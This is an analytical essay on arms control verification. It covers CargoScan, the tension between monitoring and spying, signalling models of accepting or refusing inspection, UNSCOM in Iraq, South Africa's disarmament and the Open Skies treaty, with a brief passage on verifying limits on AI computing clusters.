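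The Votkinsk plant was hard to monitor because it produced the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25 looked much like the banned SS-20 and shared its first stage. Inspectors could have told the two missiles apart by opening every canister that left the plant, but they would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25.

The second stages of the two missiles had different dimensions, however, and American engineers built a device called CargoScan that could measure them through a closed canister. The official history of the inspections, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how railcars carrying missiles passed through a large X-ray machine while American inspectors judged from the image whether the missile inside was banned. The inspectors learned what they needed to know for the treaty and little else about the SS-25.

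The Soviets still worried about the "little else" that CargoScan revealed. At one point they accused the Americans of recording images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. In March 1990 a missile left Votkinsk while the two sides were arguing about whether CargoScan was ready for use. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes this as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The two sides settled the dispute within weeks. According to FAS, they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the treaty's rules required.

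American officials knew that the Soviet Union could conceal some violations under this scheme, but they accepted it because the remaining risk of cheating seemed smaller than the risk of opening everything to inspection. In terms of the worked example, "anytime, anywhere" lay above the upper limit and satellites alone lay below the lower one. CargoScan fell between the limits, and it also widened the space between them by reducing *a*, since inspectors could check for the SS-20 without learning the secrets of the SS-25.

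The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each country went back to relying on its own intelligence. In 2013, the United States began to complain that Russia was violating the treaty. Russia denied it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission in 2016 made no progress. Inspectors might have helped, but those stationed permanently at Votkinsk would have caught only missiles that came from there.

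### Judging a new technology

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better instruments do not always make agreement easier, though CargoScan might suggest that they do. Vaynman's reason is that an instrument that improves monitoring may improve espionage just as much. Vaynman proposes three questions to ask about any new technology and applies them to small satellites, drones, AI and digital additive manufacturing (3D printing and similar methods).

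One factor is how the technology affects unilateral monitoring. In the worked example, no deal was possible when *a* was 1 and A could detect only 0.2 on its own. If better satellites raised that to 0.4 without otherwise helping A, B would need to open up much less, and any total between about 0.54 and 0.62 would support a deal.

Another factor is whether the technology gives states control over information that they can verify. The monitored side must be able to see for itself that the instrument collects only what the two sides agreed, as the Soviets could when they complained about the size of the X-ray images. A drone with a good camera flying over a base offers much less of this control, even if its operators promise to delete some of what it records.

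The result also depends on how much the technology helps with concealment. If a new way of hiding weapons halved what each inspection revealed about compliance but left the collateral information unchanged, *a* would double. In the example, raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 is enough to make a workable deal impossible.

Nearly all military technology has a civilian counterpart, and Vaynman and Volpe argued in 2023 that two features of this overlap determine how hard it is to check a limit on a technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who examines something cheap and common also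 sees the many other things around it. A deal needs more monitoring when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that monitoring does more damage if the technology is also highly integrated.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: the fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on watching from outside or on restricted inspections |
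| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | Cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear power shows why states sometimes accept intrusive inspections. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside, but what they find there reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany negotiated over such inspections in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention any military risk beyond the nuclear programme.

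The opposite happened with anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers tried three times to limit between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that the American Space Shuttle count as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions. But by then satellites were guiding conventional forces and carrying commercial traffic, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that what inspectors learned could create "an unacceptable risk".

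AI computing doesn't fit neatly into any of the four boxes. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be about as hard to control as space weapons, because military and civilian systems will differ only in their code and both will be widespread. Their survey left out components such as microprocessors, though, so this forecast goes beyond the cases they studied. Daley places the clusters of chips that train the largest models between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a big industrial installation with a conspicuous power supply, which makes unilateral monitoring easier. But the same cluster may run commercial products and intelligence work, so an inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Daley wants channels that let the inspected side verify what monitors collected, kept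 and disclosed, but concedes that nobody knows whether such channels would withstand a hostile state. Concealment may get easier, because a developer can spread a training run over several sites, and better algorithms can produce a dangerous model from a run small enough to be allowed.

### How much the cases prove

Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to differ as much as possible in period, weapon and type of state. They study Iraq between 1990 and 2003 as well as the interwar and Cold War negotiations. Finding the trade-off in such different cases is good evidence that it is common. They add that the arms races in these settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and infer that the trade-off explains a substantial part of all failures to control arms. But the percentage measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending a safer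 way to inspect would have prevented.

Nobody can measure *a* directly, either. Coe and Vaynman infer how severe the trade-off was from what officials wrote and said, but officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can say that inspections would be dangerous. Officials can also understate the danger. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad.

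This matters for the INF Treaty, their main example of a trade-off that became mild enough for a deal. They date the "anytime, anywhere" proposal to the first round of talks, between 1980 and 1983, but the press reports they cite about it come from 1987, when agreement was close. According to one of those reports, the argument inside the American government broke out because agreement had become likely. So it's possible that the United States considered the drawbacks of inspections only when it seemed about to accept them. Gorbachev's government wanted a deal and overruled the generals who said that inspections were dangerous. The smaller danger may have made the deal possible, or wanting the deal may have made the danger look smaller. The sequence of events fits both explanations, although the effort both sides put into the details of CargoScan suggests that the people who had to manage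 the danger thought it was real.

One competing explanation is that interwar governments limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the British and American records. Delegates did discuss the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but each country described whatever it relied on most as defensive. Another explanation, domestic politics, is harder to rule out. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, governments could have accepted as much monitoring as their most suspicious critics demanded. This assumes the critics could be satisfied, but people who object to a treaty itself can keep raising the standard of proof, whatever inspectors are allowed to see. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a complete test ban argued that a country might muffle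 an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real but difficult, and opponents treated any chance of success as a reason to reject the treaty.

Vaynman and Volpe try to include every modern weapon technology, 24 in all, to avoid picking cases selectively. Some technologies changed character over time, which gives them 29 episodes. Their results mostly follow the expected pattern, but 16 of the episodes involve technologies that are easy to distinguish and widely used, and only two fall in the most favourable group. They also had to classify each technology using their own judgement. The Biological Weapons Convention, the one treaty they found in the least favourable group, can reasonably be read as supporting their argument because it has no working verification, but a failure to agree would also have supported it.

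Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with Coe and Vaynman about why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but succeeded in limiting them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which made inspections unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the missiles had changed too. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its weapons, but by the 1970s the weapons stood in silos that looked nothing like a civilian launch pad. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union permanently behind in numbers, which gave it reason to refuse even without inspections.

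## Does accepting or refusing inspection show intent?

A state that refuses inspectors may be cheating, guarding some other secret or objecting to the terms, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone. Acceptance is ambiguous too, since a cheating state can let inspectors in if it expects them to find nothing. How much outsiders can learn from either answer depends on how much each kind of party stands to lose by giving it.

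### When an act is too expensive to fake

A costly signal is an act that reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by imitating it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that rivals can reassure each other this way if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes Kydd's model as a two-round game between two players. Each player is either peaceful or aggressive and does not know which the other is. In each round, both simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or compete.

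| What happens to the player | Payoff if peaceful | Payoff if aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player exploits a partner who cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| The partner exploits the player | −1 | −1 |

Aggressive and peaceful players lose equally when a partner exploits them, but only aggressive players would rather exploit a partner than cooperate. An aggressive player who shows restraint therefore gives up an opportunity that a peaceful player doesn't want.

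Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful, and that peaceful players will cooperate in the second round only with someone who cooperated in the first. Over the two rounds, a peaceful player can expect 0.67 from starting with cooperation and 0.33 from withholding it. An aggressive player can expect 0.33 from posing as peaceful in order to strike in the second round, and 0.67 from striking at once. Cooperation in the first round therefore identifies the peaceful players.

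The result depends on how much is at stake in the first round. If the first round counts for only a fifth as much as the second, an aggressive player can expect 0.60 from posing as peaceful and 0.13 from striking at once, so cooperation is no longer good evidence of intent. If it counts three times as much, even peaceful players hold back from cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation shows intent only if the first round counts for between two-thirds as much and twice as much as the second. Kydd concludes that peaceful states can always find suitable stakes, however little they trust each other. That is true here, but the range narrows quickly as trust falls. If each thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the other is peaceful, the first round has to count for between 0.20 and 0.25 times as much as the second, and a government would be unlikely to hit that range by guessing.

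Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. Among those who cooperated in the first round, the share who were peaceful players rose from under 60 per cent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 per cent at the highest. The signal worked in the direction Kydd predicted, but less well. When trust was low, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

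A state's response to inspection can signal whether it is complying. Let *G* be what a state gains if its rivals believe that it is complying, such as an end to sanctions. An honest state accepts inspectors if it would lose less than *G* by exposing its other secrets. A violator refuses if it would lose more than *G* by exposing the violation. Acceptance distinguishes the two only when *G* is greater than the honest state's loss and smaller than the violator's. If inspectors are easy to fool, the violator's loss drops below *G* and both accept. If inspectors see too much, the honest state's loss rises above *G* and both refuse.

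### Why silence is not always a confession

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers how silence can amount to an admission of guilt. They were writing about sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it to buyers, but the argument also applies to weapons.

Suppose five states have hidden 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 banned missiles, and any of them can open its depots to inspectors with no effect except to reveal its number. Their rivals know these numbers but not which state has which. If every depot stays shut, the rivals will suspect each state of having two missiles, the average, so the states with none and one will open up. The average among the remaining three is now three missiles, so the state with two opens up as well, and then the state with three does the same. Only the state with four stays shut, and its rivals can work out that it has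 four. Economists call this unraveling.

Unraveling breaks down when disclosure does harm of its own. Suppose that opening its depots would also expose a state's air defences, which would hurt it as much as being suspected of hiding three missiles. A state with no missiles that is suspected of hiding two would lose more than it gained by opening its depots, so it keeps them shut, and the other states do too. Their rivals then learn nothing from a refusal. Unraveling also fails if a state has no convincing evidence to disclose, which became one of Iraq's problems.

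### How much a refusal should count

In practice, some innocent states have reason to refuse inspections because they have other secrets to protect. In a hypothetical group of 200 states facing a demand for inspections, 100 are violators, so an outsider would initially give each state a 50 per cent chance of cheating. If 95 violators and 60 innocent states refuse, violators account for 95 of the 155 refusals, and a refusal raises the chance that a state is cheating to only about 61 per cent. If the same 95 violators but just 5 innocent states refuse, a refusal raises it to 95 per cent.

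| Kind of inspection | Violators who refuse | Innocent states that refuse | Chance that a state that refuses is cheating | Chance that a state that accepts is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, and exposes other secrets | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 61% | 11% |
| Thorough, but exposes little else | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 95% | 5% |
| Easy to fool | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 67% | 49% |

Making inspections less intrusive therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of bad intent, because it removes innocent states' reason to refuse. This holds only if the inspectors can still find violations. If they can't, as in the last row, most violators accept, and outsiders learn almost nothing from acceptance.

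Repeated refusals are easy to overrate, because an innocent state that refuses inspection to protect a secret will probably refuse every time. In that case, the chance of cheating after five refusals under the first kind of inspection is still 61 per cent, the same as after one. An analyst who treated the five refusals as independent evidence would put it at about 91 per cent.

### What inspectors sought in Iraq

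After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. A special commission, UNSCOM, was responsible for everything except the nuclear programme, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled. Iraq could not expect relief from severe economic sanctions until both bodies were satisfied.

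The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated the country's weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Saddam Hussein at first expected sanctions to last no more than three years. Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and tried to hide its nuclear and biological programmes. In the early months of inspections, inspectors often announced their destinations a day ahead, so Iraqi officials could remove banned material and return it after the visit.

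The inspections still proved more thorough than Saddam had expected. In July 1991 he ordered Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law who ran Iraq's military industries, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq failed to document the destruction, so it could not prove that it had got rid of weapons it was supposed to get rid of. One of Saddam's advisers later compared the damage that the decision to destroy them secretly did to Iraq with the damage done by invading Kuwait.

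Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. The next month Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials, afraid of what he would tell the UN, withdrew their declaration and admitted to a larger programme. They also invited UNSCOM's chairman to see boxes of weapons documents they claimed to have found at Kamel's chicken farm. Security officers had driven the boxes there by night to make Kamel look responsible for hiding them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the lids, as though somebody had thrown dirt over them.

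The Iraqi government saw handing over the documents as a gesture of goodwill. UNSCOM took them as confirmation that the highest levels of the regime had been deceiving it for four years, and began to look for the people and papers behind the concealment as well as the weapons. This brought inspectors to the Special Republican Guard, which, as the Washington Institute observed, oversaw the hiding of weapons and also protected the regime. After two standoffs in 1996, Iraq agreed to open all facilities and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns, but the obstruction continued.

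### What Saddam was protecting

Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow the government. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. This was especially dangerous for Saddam because the disputed sites included his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work but were also where he lived. An inspector there could learn how his guards operated. The Special Security Office both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam.

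Coe and Vaynman take much of this evidence from Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studied Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003. The records include tapes of meetings in which Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Koblentz also found that nearly all the incidents in which Iraq obstructed inspections involved palaces, the security office or similar sites. Iraq had no banned stockpiles to hide there by then, although a government that was hiding weapons might block such places too.

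The dispute over the palaces almost led to war in early 1998. In February the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated an accord, and by 4 April inspectors had completed their first visits to eight presidential sites (Leklem, 1998, *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'*). Iraq stopped cooperating again that August. UNSCOM eventually left, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December. Inspectors returned only in late 2002, under a new resolution that gave them access to every site. The United States invaded the following March.

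### How Washington read the refusals

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it still had banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, some intelligence analysts pointed out that fear for the regime's security could also explain the obstruction. The idea appeared publicly while UNSCOM was still at work, in a Washington Institute analysis suggesting that Saddam wanted to keep inspectors from learning how the security services functioned. That analysis also assumed, however, that he had weapons left to protect.

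In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, as they had in 1997 and 1999, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman say this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts were not surprised to find little direct evidence, since Iraq was good at hiding things. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on Iraq under President Clinton, recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the 2002 estimate matched what analysts had been telling officials for years, so the Bush administration's wish for war does not fully explain the mistake.

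Even genuine cooperation could look like deceit. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. Powell presented this as proof of obstruction. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* cites a later Pentagon report that called this reading erroneous and used the episode to show how Iraq's attempts to cooperate had backfired. A CIA review of the agency's own errors, quoted in Time, came to a similar view. Iraq had an established pattern of "cheat and retreat", so analysts took its clumsy but real moves towards openness as further proof that it could conceal things.

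The analysts had good reason to start out suspicious. Suppose that after the revelations of 1995, one of them put the chance of hidden weapons at 80 per cent. If the analyst believed that innocent states hardly ever refuse inspections, a refusal at a palace would raise that estimate to 99 per cent. If the analyst realized that 60 per cent of innocent states in Saddam's position would refuse, the estimate would still rise to 86 per cent. A better understanding of Saddam's fears would have made the analyst less certain, but probably would not have led the analyst to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

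According to a CIA account, the United States created the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003 because separate military and intelligence teams were making no progress in their search for weapons. The group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of its final report, that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam wanted to recreate it once sanctions ended. The group found no written plan for doing so.

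Saddam therefore does not fit neatly into either column of the Bayesian table, because he was still seeking advantage even though Iraq no longer had the weapons. His refusals misled Washington about what Iraq possessed, but Washington was partly right about what he wanted. Unlimited access in 1998 might have shown that the weapons were gone, but it would not have shown what Saddam meant to do after the inspectors left.

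### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

Another explanation for the obstruction is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe that Iraq still had the weapons. Saddam said as much to an FBI interviewer after his capture, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The Survey Group found that Saddam wanted such weapons mainly because of Iran, having concluded that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s.

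But a government with a reason to want weapons does not necessarily have a reason to block inspectors. A government trying to keep Iran guessing could have obstructed visits to factories, laboratories or missile bases. Koblentz's finding that the trouble was concentrated around Saddam's own security fits the fear of a coup better. The regime also ordered its scientists, on pain of death, to surrender any weapons documents they had at home, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to look armed. The tapes are better evidence than the FBI interview, because Saddam made them while the decisions were still open and gave the interview after losing power. Both motives may have been at work, since obstruction that protected the palaces would also have worried Iran.

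*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) emphasizes that admitting more about Iraq's past weapons made an end to sanctions less likely, but that continuing to deny them also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam Hussein also had trouble controlling his officials. The Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, notes that they kept behaving as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. An outsider could thus mistake a frightened official's evasions for government policy.

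On this account *G* was small. The Survey Group found that Iraq learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war. From 1998 American law openly supported regime change, so Saddam had little reason to think that proof of disarmament would bring lasting relief. A state that expects the same treatment whether or not it proves its innocence won't give up much to prove it. Saddam may also have thought proof unnecessary. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that he assumed the Americans must already know the true state of his programmes.

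### South Africa opens its records

South Africa also destroyed its weapons in secret, but it convinced the world that they were gone. It had built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh before President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Workers had dismantled the bombs by the time the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not disclose that they had existed until March 1993.

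IAEA inspectors could then go wherever they asked. They questioned people who had worked on the programme, and used the enrichment plant's operating records to check how much bomb-grade uranium it should have produced. South Africa also let them see the shafts it had dug in the Kalahari desert for a nuclear test, and made the shafts unusable while they watched. The inspectors found nothing to suggest that it had kept a bomb or the material for one.

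South Africa had destroyed weapon designs and stayed silent for almost two years after joining the treaty, so anyone who treated silence as proof of guilt would have judged it guilty too. It differed from Iraq partly because inspectors could use its records to compare the uranium it declared with the uranium it had made, while Iraq had no comparable proof of what it had destroyed in 1991. Its incentives also differed, since no foreign power was using the inspections to plan a coup against de Klerk and the government was trying to end the country's isolation. With little to lose from inspection and a large *G*, an honest South Africa had good reason to open up, while a South Africa that had kept a few bombs would have taken a serious risk by inviting inspectors to audit its uranium.

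This comparison can't establish which difference mattered most. South Africa was also negotiating an end to white rule, and its main military threats had recently receded. Its leaders therefore no longer had much use for the bombs, whereas Iraq's ruler still thought such weapons had saved him.

### Accepting as a pose and proposing in bad faith

A party seeking advantage can accept inspections that it expects to defeat. Iraq did this in 1991, when a day's notice was often enough to empty a site. In 2002, while Iraq was setting conditions for the inspectors' return, the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* warned that Saddam would make a "charade" of disarmament again. But Charles Duelfer, who later led the Iraq Survey Group, saw letting inspectors in as a "key indicator", in hindsight, that Iraq had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004).

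The weight Iraq's acceptance deserved depends on its terms. The resolution of November 2002 gave inspectors access to all sites, interviews with scientists and the right to fly over the country. A government with large stockpiles would have found it hard to hide them under those terms. But Iraq accepted them under threat of invasion, and when refusal is likely to mean war, a violator may prefer to accept inspection and gamble on hiding its weapons. Acceptance under such pressure is weaker evidence than acceptance by a state free to refuse, so what the inspectors find matters more.

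However, observers cannot consistently treat both answers as signs of guilt. If a refusal should make them more suspicious, an acceptance on the same terms should make them less so. In the first row of the Bayesian table, a refusal raises the chance of cheating from 50 to 61 per cent and an acceptance lowers it to 11. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the original 50. An observer who would become more suspicious after either answer has already made up their mind and has no need to ask for inspections.

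A government can also demand inspections because it expects a refusal. If its terms are so intrusive that 95 per cent of innocent states would refuse them, along with 95 per cent of violators, a refusal leaves the estimated chance of cheating unchanged at 50 per cent. The demand may still be good propaganda, because the public sees a state turning inspectors away and seldom asks whether an innocent state would have done the same. Some American proposals for inspecting the Soviet Union worked this way, and some people suspected that Eisenhower's 1955 offer of mutual aerial photography did too.

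The same question arises about Iraq. In November 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, prepared notes for a meeting about a possible war. According to the National Security Archive, which published them, the notes listed disputes over weapons inspections among the events that could trigger the war and included the reminder "Start now thinking about inspection demands." The notes show that the Pentagon saw a use for a refusal a year before the Security Council set its terms, but they don't show that anyone designed those terms to fail. At a British cabinet meeting in July 2002, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, thought Bush had already decided on military action but still wanted Powell to persuade him to back UN inspections.

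Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them and there would have been no war. Whether accepting inspections would have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into those who think the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Convincing inspections could have satisfied a government worried about the threat, but one seeking dominance might have found another reason to fight.

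A rival that suspects an inspection offer was meant to be refused can test it by proposing inspections that would catch the same violations but expose less. A proposer that wants assurance has reason to take the alternative seriously, while one that wanted a refusal will tend to insist on the original terms. The rival can also ask whether the proposer would accept the same inspections at home, though this requires leverage that the Soviet Union had with the United States and Iraq did not.

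## Who gained from Open Skies, and why did it collapse?

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Eisenhower wanted inspections that would leave "no frightful surprises", according to the Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* (2020), whether from a sudden attack or a secret breach of an arms agreement. Khrushchev refused. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) explains that Moscow regarded overflights as espionage and believed the Americans had more to gain from them.

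Moscow was probably right that the United States would gain more. In 1951 the CIA had expected much the same of mutual inspections, because so much of Soviet life was closed to outsiders. Suppose that each country had 100 military sites, and that maps, newspapers and travellers had already revealed 80 of the American ones but only 20 of the Soviet ones. If each side then photographed everything, the Americans would discover 80 new sites and the Soviets only 20, even though both had the same rights.

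Satellites later narrowed this gap. By May 1989, when President George H. W. Bush revived the idea, both superpowers were photographing each other from orbit. If satellites had already shown each of them 90 of the other's sites, flights would show each only ten more. A country without satellites would still gain a great deal.

Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, writes that many Russians still saw it as a way of legitimizing spying, and that Russia's slow ratification was largely why it did not take effect until January 2002. Meanwhile, the signatories made about 400 trial flights, which helped persuade Moscow that the treaty was useful, especially as Russia had fewer and fewer reconnaissance satellites.

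### How a flight worked

Open Skies was a confidence-building measure, meant to reduce misunderstanding without proving that anybody had kept to a limit. It did not limit any weapons itself. Its members, 34 at its height, made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019.

The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) sets out the rules. Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights, based loosely on its size, and could not make more flights than it accepted. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. No member could claim more than half of another's quota.

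A visiting team gave at least 72 hours' notice before it arrived and submitted its flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The host had four hours to review the plan and could request changes only for reasons of safety or logistics. It could not declare any place off limits, although the notice period gave it time to suspend a sensitive exercise. The team normally had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.

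The cameras had a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to identify a tank or a fighter aircraft but not the details of its electronics. The treaty also allowed infrared sensors and radar with coarser resolution, but members used only cameras. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), the Soviet Union worried about covert filming when the treaty was being drafted. Experts from the member states therefore examined each aircraft and its sensors before approving them, and covers over the camera windows prevented filming on the way to the host country. Host-country officers flew on board. The host received a copy of all the images, and any other member could buy one.

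These rules let the watched country see what the instruments collected, which Vaynman considers essential to keep monitoring from becoming spying. But they limited how sharp the pictures could be, not what they could show. CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, measured a missile stage and revealed little else, while an Open Skies aircraft could photograph an air base, a port and a power station in one trip. Because the treaty set no limit on weapons, nobody could object that a picture was irrelevant to compliance.

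### Who learned what

The United States had the best satellites and so needed the flights least, but it flew over Russia much more often than Russia flew over it. Sokov cites a count by the researcher Alexander Graef of 181 American flights over Russia and Belarus since 2002, against 77 Russian flights over the United States. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) quotes a former senior official who said the flights gave the Americans and their allies images of Russian railway lines, which are hard to photograph in a single satellite pass. According to the official, the images helped analysts understand how Russia might move nuclear warheads, and the Americans also used the flights to preview sites they would later inspect under nuclear treaties.

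Aircraft can fly beneath clouds that block a satellite's view, and their pictures were unclassified. Brookes (2020) considered this a substantial advantage in *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. American officials could give the images to allies quickly, whereas releasing military satellite pictures might take a long time because they could reveal sensitive intelligence methods.

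Russia gained views of North America and Europe to supplement its weaker satellites, and it built a new aircraft, the Tu-214ON, for the purpose. Europe was its main interest. Two Russian experts whom Sokov cites say that only 14 per cent of Russia's flights went over the United States. If those were the 77 flights that Graef counts, Russia made about 550 flights in all, roughly matching the "over 500" that the Russian Foreign Ministry says Russia hosted.

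The ministry nevertheless complained that the treaty favored the West. It said that NATO countries did not fly over one another and could share what they learned about Russia, while Russia had nobody to get images of NATO countries from. The complaint had some merit, because every ally could use the pictures from a single flight over Russia, while Russia had to spread its flights over dozens of countries. But the quotas kept the number of flights in each direction roughly equal, so the allies' advantage came from cooperating with each other.

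The smaller European states probably gained the most, because most of them had no satellites. Even those without aircraft, such as the Baltic states, could join another member's flight or buy its pictures. Between March and July 2014, during the crisis over Crimea and eastern Ukraine, members flew 22 missions over southwestern Russia and Ukraine, according to Brookes. The pictures did not settle the argument about what Russia was doing. Western governments were warning of a Russian build-up on the border, while the Russian Foreign Ministry counted 19 flights in the area and said they proved there was no build-up. But governments without satellites at least had their own evidence, which they could discuss openly.

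### The disputes

Members disagreed about the rules from the start and settled many of their differences in the treaty's commission in Vienna. The disputes in this table lasted longer or did more damage.

| Year | Restriction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Russia bars flights within 10 km of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia | It regards these Georgian regions as independent states outside the treaty |
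| 2012 | Georgia bars all Russian flights | It is defending its territorial integrity |
| 2014 | Russia limits flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km | Long flights disrupt civil aviation |
| 2017 | The United States limits flights over Hawaii and ends overnight stops at some air bases | It is responding to Russian restrictions |
| 2019 | Russia refuses one segment of a US–Canadian flight, over the military exercise Tsentr-2019 | The airspace is too crowded to be safe |

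The border dispute had no technical solution. The treaty prohibited flights within 10 kilometres of a non-member's border, so accepting Russia's ban meant accepting that the two regions were independent countries. Because of the dispute, members could not agree on quotas for 2018 and made no regular flights that year. Russia lifted the ban in April 2018 but restored it in 2019 because Georgia still refused Russian flights.

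Kaliningrad is a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia said that visiting aircraft had flown back and forth across it for up to 1,600 kilometres, disrupting its only international airport. Under the new limit, a team could still reach any point in the territory but could not photograph all of it in one flight. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that a single flight still covered 77 to 98 per cent of Kaliningrad, compared with 2.7 per cent of Alaska, where the United States had set its own limit. The comparison proves little because Alaska is about a hundred times as large. A flight that covered 77 per cent of Kaliningrad would miss nearly a quarter of it, which could matter a good deal to its neighbours.

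In February 2020 Russia allowed American, Estonian and Lithuanian observers to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. Sokov sees this as a sign that Russia was ready to compromise, though too late. Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, thought it showed that Russia treated its obligations as "guidelines or options".

The refusal in 2019 was arguably more serious, because large exercises were the kind of activity the treaty was supposed to make visible. Russia said it had offered new dates, which the observers rejected. A later flight would have been a poor substitute if the exercise had ended by then.

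The State Department had expressed concern about Russian restrictions for years before it first formally found a violation in April 2018, in the first compliance report that the Trump administration had drafted in full. European governments shared many of the concerns, but Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that no other member suggested that Russia's breaches were serious enough to endanger the treaty. When the United States announced its withdrawal, twelve European states expressed regret and said they would continue to implement the treaty.

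### Was Russia choosing targets?

In May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Russia had "weaponized" the treaty and appeared to be using Open Skies images to plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. American military officials had been raising similar concerns since at least 2016, when the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russia was collecting "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure.

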